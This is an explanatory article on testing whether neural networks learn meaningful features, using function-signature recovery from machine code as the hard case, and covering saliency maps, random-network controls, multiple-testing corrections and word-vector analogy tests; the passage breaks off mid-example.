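# How to check whether a neural network has learned meaningful features: analogy tests, saliency maps and projections, with machine code as the hard case

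## The question, and a network that reads machine code

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the numbers in those layers, called weights, until the outputs match a large set of labelled examples, and nobody writes down the rule that the network follows. Developers usually judge the network by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples not used in training. Interpretability research studies how the network produces those answers. Much of it concerns features, which are properties of the input that the network's internal numbers represent, such as an edge in a photograph or the tense of a verb.

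Test accuracy does not show what a network relies on. Suppose that in a collection of animal photographs, all the cows stand on grass and no other animal does. A network that responds to grass and a network that responds to cows will get the same score, because the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs. Grass is a shortcut here, an input cue that predicts the label in the data but is irrelevant to the task. The two networks will give different answers only on a photograph that breaks the pattern, such as one of a cow on a beach, and the wrong network may already be in use by then.

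People who look inside a network for reassurance tend to ask several things at once. Four questions are worth keeping apart:

- Is the feature represented, so that someone could recover the property from the network's internal numbers?
- Is it recognisable, so that an expert in the domain would see in it something the expert already knows?
- Does the network use it, so that the output would change if the feature did?
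- Does it recur, on other inputs and in other copies of the network that start training from different random weights?

A yes to one of these questions is fairly weak evidence for a yes to the others. A network that sorts photographs by animal probably carries some information about the weather, because weather affects the pixels, but it may never use that information. It may also use a feature that no expert has a word for. And a pattern found in one trained copy on thirty well-chosen inputs can be absent on other inputs or in another copy.

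### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation of a network's output is plausible if it agrees with what a human expert expects, and faithful if it reflects what the network computes. Suppose a heat map colours each part of a photograph by its supposed importance to the network that responds to grass. If the map marks the cow, viewers will find it convincing even though the network is responding to the grass, so the map is plausible but not faithful. A map that marks the grass is faithful and exposes the shortcut, but some viewers will conclude that it is broken because it doesn't match what they expect.

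Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticised researchers for often confusing plausibility with faithfulness, and they illustrated the problem with an invented explanation system that highlights parts of a text. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who work with this system will do better at their task because highlighted punctuation warns them of errors, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility and should play no part in tests of faithfulness. They reasoned that if people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

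*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly defines plausibility as an interpretation's power to convince, regardless of whether the interpretation is faithful or the model is correct. The stakes depend on who acts on the explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), which covers large language models' explanations of their own answers, gives the example of a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation from a diagnostic system and treats the patient wrongly.

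An explanation probably can't be perfectly faithful. It is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out, and a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore wanted researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs, instead of collecting single counterexamples.

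### Instructions, registers and the stack

Machine code is a good domain for testing these distinctions because written rules determine part of the right answer. A compiler translates source code, in a language such as C, into instructions for the processor. Each instruction is one machine operation with its operands. For example, `mov %rdi,%rax` copies the contents of rdi into rax (the destination comes last in this notation). Names with a percent sign are registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor. The 64-bit version of the x86 processor family, called x86-64 or x64, has sixteen general-purpose registers. Data that does not fit in them goes to memory, much of it to the stack, a region that grows and shrinks as functions start and finish. The instruction `push %edi` puts the contents of edi, the 32-bit counterpart of rdi, on top of the stack.

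When one function calls another, the first is the caller, the second is the callee, and the values the caller passes are arguments. A function's signature consists mainly of the number and types of its arguments. The calling convention is the rule that sets where the caller puts the arguments, so that the callee can find them. Princeton University's *The System V AMD64 Function Call Conventions* describes the convention on 64-bit Linux for students. The caller places the first six arguments in the registers rdi, rsi, rdx, rcx, r8 and r9, in that order, and later finds the result in rax. The return address, where the caller will resume, goes on the stack.

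That order applies to integers and pointers. Jan Hubicka's *Function Calling Sequence* (2003), an early draft of the standard, puts floating-point values in a separate set of registers and any further arguments on the stack. Its rules apply only to global functions. A function that no other part of the program can reach may use a different convention, though the draft recommends the standard one. On 32-bit x86, the usual convention puts all arguments on the stack.

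Compilation removes most of what the programmer wrote. *From Heuristics to Transformers* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recovering types from programs, describes how a named structure or a text buffer becomes a series of loads and stores. Vendors often also strip the program of its symbol names and debugging records. Security analysts want to recover the function signatures, for example to use in control-flow integrity, a defence against attackers who redirect a running program to code of their choice. If the defender knows how many arguments each function takes, the defence can refuse any call whose caller and callee do not match. A wrong count can let an attack through or block a legitimate call.

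### How an expert counts arguments

Here is a short function, written for illustration, with a gloss on each line:

```
mov   %rdi,%rax     copy rdi into rax
imul  %rsi,%rax     multiply rax by rsi
add   %rdx,%rax     add rdx to rax
mov   $10,%rcx      put the number 10 into rcx
imul  %rcx,%rax     multiply rax by rcx
ret                 return to the caller
```

An expert checks which argument registers the function reads before writing to them. It reads rdi, rsi and rdx first, so their values must have come from the caller. The register rcx is also one of the six, but the fourth line overwrites it before the fifth line reads it, so it does not count as an argument here. The function never uses r8 or r9. It therefore takes three arguments, and in C it would compute (a × b + c) × 10.

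Since callers fill the registers in a fixed order, the last register to pass this test gives the count. A function that reads rdx before writing to it but ignores rsi still takes at least three arguments. *When Function Signature Recovery Meets Compiler Optimization* (Lin and Gao, 2021) describes TypeArmor, a security tool that works essentially this way, with extra provisions for functions that accept a variable number of arguments. *DeCompCert* (2026), a system that turns machine code for 64-bit ARM processors back into C, also treats a read before the first write as a sign of a parameter. But it uses this only to rank candidate signatures, because the code does not determine a unique one. A 64-bit value, for example, may be an integer or a pointer.

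How well the rule works depends on the compiler's optimisation level, which sets how far the compiler rewrites code for speed or size. The two compilers that matter here are GCC and clang. GCC's guide, *Optimization Levels*, describes O0 as almost no optimisation, O1 as moderate and O2 as full. O3 adds more aggressive inlining, in which the compiler copies the body of one function into another, and tries to process several loop steps at once. The exact set of rewrites changes from release to release. Lin and Gao note that at O0 functions move all their arguments onto the stack, so even an argument that the function never needs leaves a visible read. Optimisation removes these unnecessary reads, which were evidence that the argument existed.

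One of their examples is `jpeg_free_large`, which clang at level O2 reduces to two instructions:

```
mov   %rsi,%rdi
jmpq  free
```

The source code declares three arguments. The function uses only the second, an object whose memory is to be released, so it moves that object into first position and jumps to the library function `free`. An expert applying the rule finds a write to rdi, a read of rsi and no mention of rdx, and concludes that the function takes two arguments. The callers still load all three registers, so someone who looked at a call site would do better. But call sites can lack evidence too. In another of Lin and Gao's examples, a call with four arguments has no preparatory instructions before it, because the four values are already in the right registers.

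Lin and Gao list eight ways in which optimisation interferes, and they found cases that no analysis of the code can decide. They also re-ran TypeArmor on the programs its makers had used, this time compiled with different compiler versions. Its accuracy on callees fell from the published 83.26% to 72.89%.

A network that predicts three arguments from the two instructions in `jpeg_free_large` is correct, but it cannot have based that prediction on an access to the third argument, because the instructions contain none. It may have learned that functions of this shape usually take three arguments in the programs it trained on. The prediction counts toward accuracy however the network reached it.

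### Embeddings

A network computes with numbers, so instructions must be converted to numbers before it can process them. An embedding is a learned list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word, an instruction or a whole function inside a network. Ideally, items with something in common get similar vectors. Giving each distinct instruction a serial number would also work as input, but instructions with consecutive numbers might have nothing in common.

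Skip-gram training, which comes from work on human language, obtains such vectors from raw sequences without any labels. Each instruction starts with a random vector. The training program moves along the code and, at every position, tries to predict the neighbouring instructions from the one in the middle. If v is the vector of the middle instruction w, and each possible neighbour c has a second vector u for its role as a neighbour, the predicted probability of c is

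P(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ_k exp(u_k · v_w)

where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, and the sum runs over all instructions in the vocabulary. After each prediction the program shifts the vectors slightly so that the neighbours that did occur become more probable. (The full sum is expensive, so implementations often compare the true neighbours with a few randomly drawn ones.) After many passes, two instructions that keep the same company have similar vectors.

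This procedure uses no information about what an instruction does. `push %rbx` and `push %r12` may well end up close together because compilers use both at the start of functions to save the caller's registers. Instructions that add one and subtract one have opposite effects, but they may also end up close together if they occur in the same surroundings. We therefore have to test whether the vectors hold anything an expert would call meaning.

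### EKLAVYA

*Neural Nets Can Learn Function Type Signatures From Binaries* (Chua, Shen and colleagues, USENIX Security 2017) presents EKLAVYA, a system that infers function signatures from disassembled code, the readable listing of a program's instructions. The researchers gave it no rules about calling conventions and no description of what any instruction does.

EKLAVYA has four tasks. It infers the number of a function's arguments and, separately, their types, each from two sources. The callee tasks use the function's own instructions, and the caller tasks use up to 500 instructions that precede a direct call to it. The types are coarse: integer, character, floating-point number, pointer, enumeration, union and structure, with integers of all sizes in one class.

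Each instruction first becomes a 256-dimensional embedding. The embeddings then go, one at a time, into a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the sequence so far, itself a vector, and updates it at every step. EKLAVYA's network consists of gated recurrent units, whose update has roughly the form

h_t = (1 − z_t) × h_(t−1) + z_t × g_t

h_t is the summary after instruction t, and g_t is a candidate for the new summary, computed from the current instruction and the old summary. The gate z_t holds numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old summary the candidate replaces. The network learns how to compute both g_t and z_t. It stacks three such layers, each taking the summaries of the layer below as its input, and a final step turns the result into a choice among the possible counts or types. In principle this design could carry out the expert's procedure, since a summary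 can record which registers the function has written so far, but that isn't evidence that the network does so.

The labels were easy to get because Chua and colleagues worked with open-source Linux packages, which they could compile with debugging information that records every function's true signature. The network receives a function's instructions and, during training, its label. They also removed duplicate functions. Programs in a package often share library code, and if one copy of a function is in the training set and another is in the test set, a network can score well by memorizing. Removing duplicates cannot eliminate every near-copy, such as one source function that compiles slightly differently at O2 and O3.

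EKLAVYA reached about 84% accuracy on argument counts and 81% on types, on programs compiled with gcc and clang for 32-bit and 64-bit x86. In *Analyzing and revivifying function signature inference using deep learning*, Lin, Singhal and colleagues (2024) compiled the same eight packages with newer compilers, which gives a rough idea of how well guessing would do. At O0, 32.5% of their functions took one argument and 31.4% took two, so always answering "one" would be right about a third of the time. EKLAVYA's accuracy on argument counts was far higher, so it had clearly learned something.

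These averages include a steep drop from unoptimised to optimised code, though. For argument counts from x64 callees, accuracy was 97.48% at O0 and 76.24% at O1. One would expect roughly this drop if the network depended on visible accesses to arguments, which unoptimised code always contains and optimised code often lacks. One would also expect it if the network had learned little beyond the stereotyped opening of unoptimised functions, and the accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations. When Lin and colleagues retrained EKLAVYA on their newer binaries, the gap was smaller, with accuracy of 98.7% on unoptimised code and 87.7% on optimised code. They attributed most of the errors to missing evidence in the code and thought the network's capacity to learn was adequate.

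Zheng and colleagues place EKLAVYA in a generation of systems that treated code as sentences, and they report higher accuracy from later networks that work on data-flow graphs and from Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Transformers can relate distant instructions directly, whereas recurrent networks tend to lose information about them. Compiler optimisation still makes the task harder. In *REBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models on stripped programs, every model tested recovered names less well from optimised code (O1 to O3) than from unoptimised code (O0), though some of the models were several years old.

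EKLAVYA is still worth studying closely because its developers looked for evidence of meaningful learning as well as measuring accuracy, and chose the architecture partly on that basis. They looked for analogies between instruction embeddings, plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, and computed saliency scores, which measure how strongly each instruction affects the output. They reported that the network had learned, among other things, compiler conventions and "use-before-write patterns", which experts use to count arguments. Lin and colleagues computed saliency scores for their retrained version and found that it gave the most weight to instructions that do not access arguments, especially in optimised code.

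It made sense to look beyond accuracy, because a network that overfits or relies on a quirk of one compiler will fail on other people's binaries, where its users have no labels and may not notice. But if a team chooses an architecture because its internals look the most meaningful, those internals become weaker evidence that it has learned meaningful features, since one of several candidates will look best by luck.

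Chua and colleagues also had to interpret saliency maps over machine code, which are usually harder to judge than those over images. Anyone can see whether a heat map over a photograph falls on the cow. A saliency map over a function is a column of instructions with a number beside each, and most readers, including many programmers, don't know which instructions should score high. A single instruction is hard to interpret on its own. *Neural Reverse Engineering of Stripped Binaries using Augmented Control Flow Graphs* (2019) points out that a register's name carries little information, and that the constant 4 may be a position on the stack, a value for a function call or an index into a table of jump targets. To decide whether a high score on `mov %rsi,%rdi` makes sense, a reader has to know the calling convention and check whether any earlier instruction wrote to rsi.

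Such a reader would still be judging plausibility, like the person looking at the cow. But with machine code, a short script can apply the read-before-write rule to every function in a test set and mark the instructions that reveal an argument. A researcher can then compare the network's scores with a standard fixed before anyone saw the scores.

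## What to write down and what to compare with before looking inside

Even with a script that marks the argument-revealing instructions, a researcher has to decide which functions to run it on, how much agreement counts as success, and how much agreement to expect from a network that has learned nothing. These decisions are best made before producing any heat maps, because someone looking for a meaningful pattern can find one in almost any heat map.

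Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, attributed some of the field's illusory progress to a shortage of claims that a result could contradict. They were especially wary of pictures, partly because researchers who browse examples by eye may unintentionally pick the ones that fit their hypothesis. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, similarly called for falsifiable claims and judged that many current claims about networks' mechanisms still fall short.

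### Predictions and pass marks

The first step is to list the features the network should have if it learned the task. For argument counting in 64-bit Linux code, a network that learned the expert's rule should respond differently to a read of rdx if an earlier instruction wrote to rdx. It should distinguish the six argument registers, since their order determines the count. Swapping rbx and r12 throughout a function should not change its answer, because neither register carries arguments. "The network understands calling conventions" is too vague to list, because it is unclear what observation would contradict it.

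Each prediction then needs a result that would count against it, preferably a number. A researcher might write down (the figures are invented) that the instruction reading the last argument register will be among the three highest saliency scores in at least 70% of functions, and that this share will be at least 20 points higher than in untrained copies of the network. A share of 55% would then be a failure, but without the written threshold the researcher could easily report it as "the network often relies on argument registers". *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, defends numerical thresholds on the grounds that when a claim misses one fixed in advance, nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker claim.

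The method also needs checking. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends asking how likely the method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent, and suggests trying it on a system whose design is known. One such system could be a hand-written program that guesses a function's argument count only from its length. If the method gives argument registers high scores on that program too, high scores on the network are weak evidence that it uses those registers.

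Next the researcher fixes the sample and the measure. The researcher might draw 500 functions at random from packages not used in training, and score optimised and unoptimised code separately because EKLAVYA's accuracy differs so much between them. The measure should be a formula that a script can compute. If it needs tuning, the researcher should tune it on functions outside the sample.

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, followed this order with networks that solve equations from physics. They used probes, small models trained to read a property from a network's internal numbers, to test whether such a network represents the separate terms of its own equation. They developed the analysis on one set of equations. Then they wrote five predictions, the pass marks and the scoring rules into their code, stored a timestamped record of it, and only afterwards trained networks on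 three new equations. To pass, a probe had to recover at least 0.05 more of a term's variation than it did in nearly all of 23 comparison networks. One prediction, a negative control, was that the probe would not pass on the overall size of the solution, which any network represents.

All five predictions held, though one of the 24 individual items failed. In one case the probe recovered 0.991 of the variation in a diffusion term, while the 95th percentile for the comparison networks was 0.149. The threshold was fixed beforehand, so readers don't have to wonder how many others were tried.

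### What each control rules out

A control is a comparison case that lacks the feature and goes through the same analysis. Different controls remove different things, so the choice depends on which alternative explanation the researcher wants to rule out.

If an untrained network, with the same architecture but random weights, scores as well as the trained one, the architecture and the input can produce that score without training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examined sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal vectors as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. A language model describes each direction in words, and a score measures how well the description predicts where the direction is active. For language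 models of up to about seven billion weights, the scores from randomised networks were often close to those from trained ones.

Heap and colleagues suspected that text already has a sparse structure and that random layers preserve or even amplify it. They did find a difference that did not show up in the score. Directions in the randomised networks tended to respond to one or a few particular word fragments, whereas each direction in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range.

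Heap and colleagues used three kinds of randomised network: one with the original starting weights, one with new random weights on the same scale as the trained ones, and one that kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else. The last is the right control for measuring what the later layers add to the embeddings. One can also randomise the tool used to look inside the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) held parts of the autoencoders at or near random values during training and still got an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for full training.

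A random embedding replaces only the first step of the network. Each distinct instruction gets an arbitrary vector, and the later layers train as usual. If accuracy stays the same, the task did not require a learned arrangement of the instruction vectors.

Shuffling the labels can rule out a lucky match between predictions and labels. In *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026), a classifier guessed from brain recordings which of ten digits a person was silently saying, and was right on 22.6% of 1,000 test items. The researchers then kept its predictions fixed and shuffled the test labels 100,000 times. The median accuracy was 10.0%, and no shuffle reached 22.6%. A stricter test is to retrain the network on shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise, and repeat the whole analysis.

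Shuffled controls can also be far too easy to beat. Patil and colleagues rejected shuffling because their physical quantities vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling destroys that smoothness, so every smooth quantity passed the test. Machine code has a similar problem because reads of argument registers are likely to cluster near the start of a function. If a researcher shuffles the expert's marks among all of a function's instructions, a network that merely scores early instructions highly will beat the shuffled version. Swapping marks between functions of similar length would preserve the clustering and make a fairer control.

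A partly trained checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. If a feature is already at full strength when the network's accuracy is barely above guessing, the feature alone cannot be enough to produce the accuracy that comes later. Comparing with a network trained on a different task rules out the possibility that any training at all would produce the feature. Most of Patil and colleagues' comparison networks were of this kind.

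Finally, a simple non-neural baseline shows how well the task can be done without a network. For argument counting, it could be a script that finds the highest-numbered argument register mentioned in the first ten instructions. Patil and colleagues tried to predict each term of their equations from a polynomial in position, time and the network's own output. For one group of terms, the polynomial recovered 0.81 to 0.96 of the variation, so the probes' success on those terms gave little information about the hidden layers. For the diffusion terms, the polynomial recovered only 0.36 to 0.70, while the probes recovered about 0.99.

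A network that has learned something can still tie with a control. Patil and colleagues' network solved the heat equation with an error of 0.1%, yet probes for the solution's features did equally well on untrained networks. The solution was a smooth bump, which almost any network can represent. In such a case, the researcher needs to test a harder feature.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, they tested each small cube of the image separately for a change in signal while the photographs were showing, a common method at the time. They found a cluster of "active" cubes in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. A scan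 can contain 130,000 cubes, and with that many tests some will show a change by chance. When they corrected for the number of tests, no active cubes remained, even at lenient thresholds.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. The researchers gave BERT, a widely studied language model, random weights, so that it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's vectors at each layer. They then extracted each layer's principal components, the directions along which the averaged vectors vary most, and checked whether each component correlated with the review's sentiment (positive or negative). Many combinations of layer and component had p-values below 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least that strong would appear less than 5% of the time if there were no real relationship. Simple probes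 trained on each layer also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

The correlations were mostly luck, like the salmon's brain activity, and the researchers left out the correction on purpose. The probe succeeded because a random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence carries traces of which words occurred. A probe trained on labelled reviews can learn that traces of "terrible" go with negative reviews. The sentiment information is in the vectors, but it comes from the text and the probe's training, and BERT contributed no understanding of sentiment.

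### A test against randomised copies

The paper proposes comparing the trained network with many randomised copies and turning the comparison into a p-value. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the kind of randomisation, such as new weights throughout or new weights everywhere except the embeddings.
2. Choose one number that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe on examples not used to train it.
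3. Run the whole analysis on the trained network and record the score, T_obs.
4. Make B randomised copies and run the whole analysis on each, including training a new probe, to get B further scores.
5. Count the copies that score at least T_obs, and compute p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1).

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict from a network's internal numbers whether a function's first argument is a pointer. It is a pointer in half of the sample's functions. The probe scores 81% on the trained network. On 99 randomised copies of the network it averages 74%, and two copies reach 81% or more. The p-value is (1 + 2) / (99 + 1) = 0.03, below the usual limit of 0.05.

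The formula works because, if training made no difference, the trained network would be one more draw from the same collection. Its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so the chance of ranking in the top three would be 3%. The ones added in the formula count the trained network as a member of that collection, so p can never be zero. The smallest possible value is 0.01 with 99 copies and about 0.048 with 20.

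The size of the gap matters as much as the p-value. The probe in the example beats guessing by 31 percentage points, but a probe on an average randomised copy of the network beats it by 24, so training accounts for only the remaining 7.

In the paper's experiments, comparing the trained model with randomised copies instead of with guessing removed much of the apparent evidence for learned features. On film-review sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from 100 randomised copies. On parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only the middle layers stayed significantly above the copies. In the third experiment, the researchers used probes on a small language model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 0.45 of the variation, which fell to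 about 0.38 after the embeddings passed through randomised layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the randomised ones. The researchers concluded that this model learns something about geography beyond what its embeddings contain.

A noisy measure or a small sample can hide a real difference between the trained network and the copies, so a failure to beat the copies is weaker evidence than it looks. In the sentiment experiment, the trained network's advantage over the copies grew in the later layers, which suggests that the difference was real.

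### Correcting for many tests, and what correction leaves untouched

Testing many layers, components or instructions makes false successes more likely, as in the salmon study. With a p-value limit of 0.05, twenty independent tests on pure noise produce at least one false success about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, so with twenty tests each p-value must be below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false success below 5%, but it misses many real effects.

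The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false successes among the results that pass. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which uses it to compare groups of neurons with random groups, gives the rule. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest position k for which

p_k ≤ k × α / m

and accept the first k results, where α is the tolerated share of false ones. Suppose five layers give the invented p-values 0.004, 0.018, 0.027, 0.041 and 0.20, and α is 0.05. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three layers pass. Bonferroni would accept only the first layer, and with no correction four would pass. This version of the procedure assumes that the tests are independent, which neighbouring layers of one network are not.

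Correcting for multiple tests also affects how many randomised copies a researcher needs. With 99 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, so with more than five tests no result can pass a Bonferroni correction at 0.05, however strong the effect is.

Neither correction helps if the comparison is wrong. If a probe scores 74% on a random network, its score is well above the 50% expected from guessing, even after any adjustment for the number of tests. The mistake is to treat guessing as the alternative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the uncorrected correlations the easy case for this reason. Bennett and colleagues also warned against selecting the most responsive spots and then reporting the strength of their response from the same data, an error that correction doesn't fix. The equivalent in a network would be to pick the neuron that correlates best with pointer arguments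 and report that correlation as the finding. The correlation would usually be lower in a fresh sample.

A deeper problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations can fit equally well. For example, a network might copy its input, a 0 or a 1, into two places, A and B, and output 1 if either holds a 1. Someone who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the behaviour and concludes that A is the mechanism, while someone who switches off A concludes that B is. More data of the same kind will never settle the disagreement. But if the input is 0 and the experimenter forces A to 1, the output changes, which the explanation based on B alone cannot account for. Forcing B to 1 also changes the output, which A alone cannot explain, so the complete explanation has to include both.

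The researchers therefore want explanations treated as statistical estimates and reported with their uncertainty and a control. They exempt exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses. The exemption seems right, as long as the same data aren't later used to test those hypotheses.

### Random embeddings for machine code

In *On the Role of Pre-trained Embeddings in Binary Code Analysis*, Maier, Weißberg and Rieck (2025) ran the random-embedding control on a large scale. They compiled eight Debian Linux source packages with GCC and clang at levels O0 to O3, which gave 1.2 million functions and 129 million instructions. All functions from one source package went into either the training set or the test set, so that shared code could not leak between them. The five tasks were to identify a function's compiler, optimisation level, number of arguments and type of first argument, and to recognise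 functions compiled from the same source. For the two tasks about arguments, they reused EKLAVYA's network design.

The comparison covered four pre-trained embeddings and two alternatives. Word2Vec uses skip-gram training on whole instructions, much as EKLAVYA does. Instruction2Vec and Asm2Vec build each vector from the parts of an instruction, and PalmTree is a Transformer that takes the surrounding instructions into account. The two alternatives are end-to-end learning, in which the network learns its vectors together with the task, and a random embedding, which gives each instruction a random vector.

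In the table, the first number in each cell is the accuracy with all 1.16 million labelled training functions, and the second is the accuracy with only about 4,500. In both cases, the pre-trained embeddings were learned from all of the unlabelled training code.

| Embedding | Compiler | Optimisation level | Number of arguments | Type of first argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.80 / 0.55 | 0.92 / 0.87 |
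| Instruction2Vec | 0.95 / 0.83 | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.53 | 0.92 / 0.82 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.68 / 0.63 | 0.83 / 0.59 | 0.93 / 0.90 |
| PalmTree | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.86 / 0.59 | 0.94 / 0.87 |
| End-to-end | 0.96 / 0.89 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.57 | 0.94 / 0.88 |
| Random | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.67 / 0.58 | 0.88 / 0.60 | 0.94 / 0.89 |

When labels were plentiful, the random embedding matched or beat every pre-trained one on three of the four tasks and was 0.02 behind the best on the fourth. Pre-training helped when labels were scarce, but mainly for identifying the compiler and the optimisation level. In identifying the compiler, Word2Vec and PalmTree kept an accuracy of 0.94, while the random embedding fell to 0.87. In predicting argument counts, the random embedding had the highest accuracy even with few labels.

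The random embedding fell behind the best embeddings in recognising functions from the same source, and with one of the two network designs it gained nothing from more training data. It was also weaker on argument types, which plain accuracy doesn't show because some types are much more common than others. When every type counts equally, the random embedding scored about 0.49 with all the labels, while PalmTree scored about 0.60 and Asm2Vec about 0.63.

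Maier and colleagues suggested that, without a particular task, the relations between instructions are less rich than those between words. Word2Vec may also have scored lower than random vectors on argument counts (0.80 against 0.88) for another reason. Skip-gram training may give similar vectors to instructions that differ only in their registers, while random vectors keep all the instructions distinct, and counting arguments depends on those register differences.

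A random embedding carries no information about what an instruction does, yet EKLAVYA's recurrent layers can learn to count arguments from it. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a network's instruction vectors are meaningfully arranged. A meaningful arrangement also doesn't show that the network needs it. Since EKLAVYA's instruction vectors come from skip-gram training, any sensible relations among them are only indirect evidence about how the later layers count.

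## Analogy tests on word vectors: the procedure and what it measures

Skip-gram training gives similar vectors to items that occur in similar surroundings. Beyond this similarity, the analogy test checks whether the offset (difference) between two vectors represents a relation that other pairs share. If the offset from man to woman matches the offset from king to queen, then adding woman − man to king should give a point near queen. Chua and colleagues applied this test to machine instructions, but the test and most of what is known about its faults come from work on English words, where any reader can judge the answers.

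### From animals to word vectors

The idea is older than word embeddings. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, proposed that people solve analogies by moving through a mental space. They took their space from the psychologist Nancy Henley, who had asked people to rate how different 30 common mammals were from one another and had turned the ratings into positions in three dimensions. For the problem "A is to B as C is to what?", the ideal answer lies at the point

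I = C + B − A

so that the four points form a parallelogram. Rumelhart and Abrahamson gave 35 students thirty problems, such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", each with four animals to rank. The four lay at different distances from I. The closest animal received 70.9% of the first choices and the most distant one less than 5%.

The students chose from four listed animals, whereas the modern test searches a whole vocabulary. The space also came from human judgements, so the experiment could only show that people's analogies agree with their ideas of similarity.

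Forty years later, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the same arithmetic worked on vectors that neural networks had learned from text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) introduced what became the standard test set, usually called the Google set. The procedure, known as the vector offset method, has five steps:

1. Collect pairs of words with one relation, such as a country and its capital.
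2. Take two of the pairs, (a, a*) and (b, b*), and hide b*.
3. Compute d = b + (a* − a).
4. Find the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to d, leaving out a, a* and b.
5. Count the answer as correct only if that word is b*, and average over all questions.

The cosine similarity of two vectors x and y is x · y / (|x| |y|), where |x| is the length of x. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

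The Google set has 8,869 semantic questions, on topics such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 grammatical ones, on topics such as plurals and verb forms. These numbers make the evidence look larger than it is, because the questions are combinations of word pairs from handwritten lists. A list of 68 American cities with their states produced about 2,500 questions. The 506 questions on common capitals come from only 23 pairs (23 × 22 = 506), so a single country with an oddly placed vector would affect 44 of them.

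### Scoring rules

Step 4 is the additive rule. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, rewrote it in a form that makes it much less mysterious. If all vectors have length 1, the rule picks the word x that maximises

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)

The dot product of x with d = b − a + a* splits into three dot products, and the length of d is the same for every candidate. The rule therefore favors a word that is similar to b and a* but not to a, without comparing the two offsets directly.

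One large term can dominate such a sum. Levy and Goldberg's example is "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", where the additive rule chose Mosul over Iraq. In one set of vectors, Mosul scored 0.244 (similarity to Baghdad) + 0.031 (to England) − 0.031 (to London) = 0.244, while Iraq scored 0.206 + 0.049 − 0.038 = 0.217. Iraq is more similar to England than Mosul is, since both are countries, but Mosul's greater similarity to Baghdad outweighed this.

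Their multiplicative rule reduces the problem by picking the word that maximises

cos(x, b) × cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

where the small constant prevents division by zero. (For neural embeddings, whose cosines can be negative, they first rescaled the similarities to lie between 0 and 1.) Iraq now wins by 0.259 to 0.236. On the Google set, the multiplicative rule raised the accuracy of skip-gram embeddings from 62.7% to 66.7%.

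Levy and Goldberg also tried a rule that seems closer to the idea of a shared offset. It picks the word x for which the direction of x − b is closest to that of a* − a. Its accuracy on the Google set was only 14.5%. Given "man is to woman as king is to what?", they explained, the rule is likely to pick a feminine word unrelated to kings. On another task with a short list of related candidates, it scored 44.8%, compared with 38.5% for the additive rule. So the additive rule's success with a whole vocabulary seems to depend a lot on its preference for words close to b.

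### The forbidden answers

The exclusion in step 4 looks like a technicality, but most of the reported successes depend on it. Take four invented words with two-dimensional vectors:

a = (1, 8), a* = (1, 9), b = (10, 0), b* = (10, 2.2)

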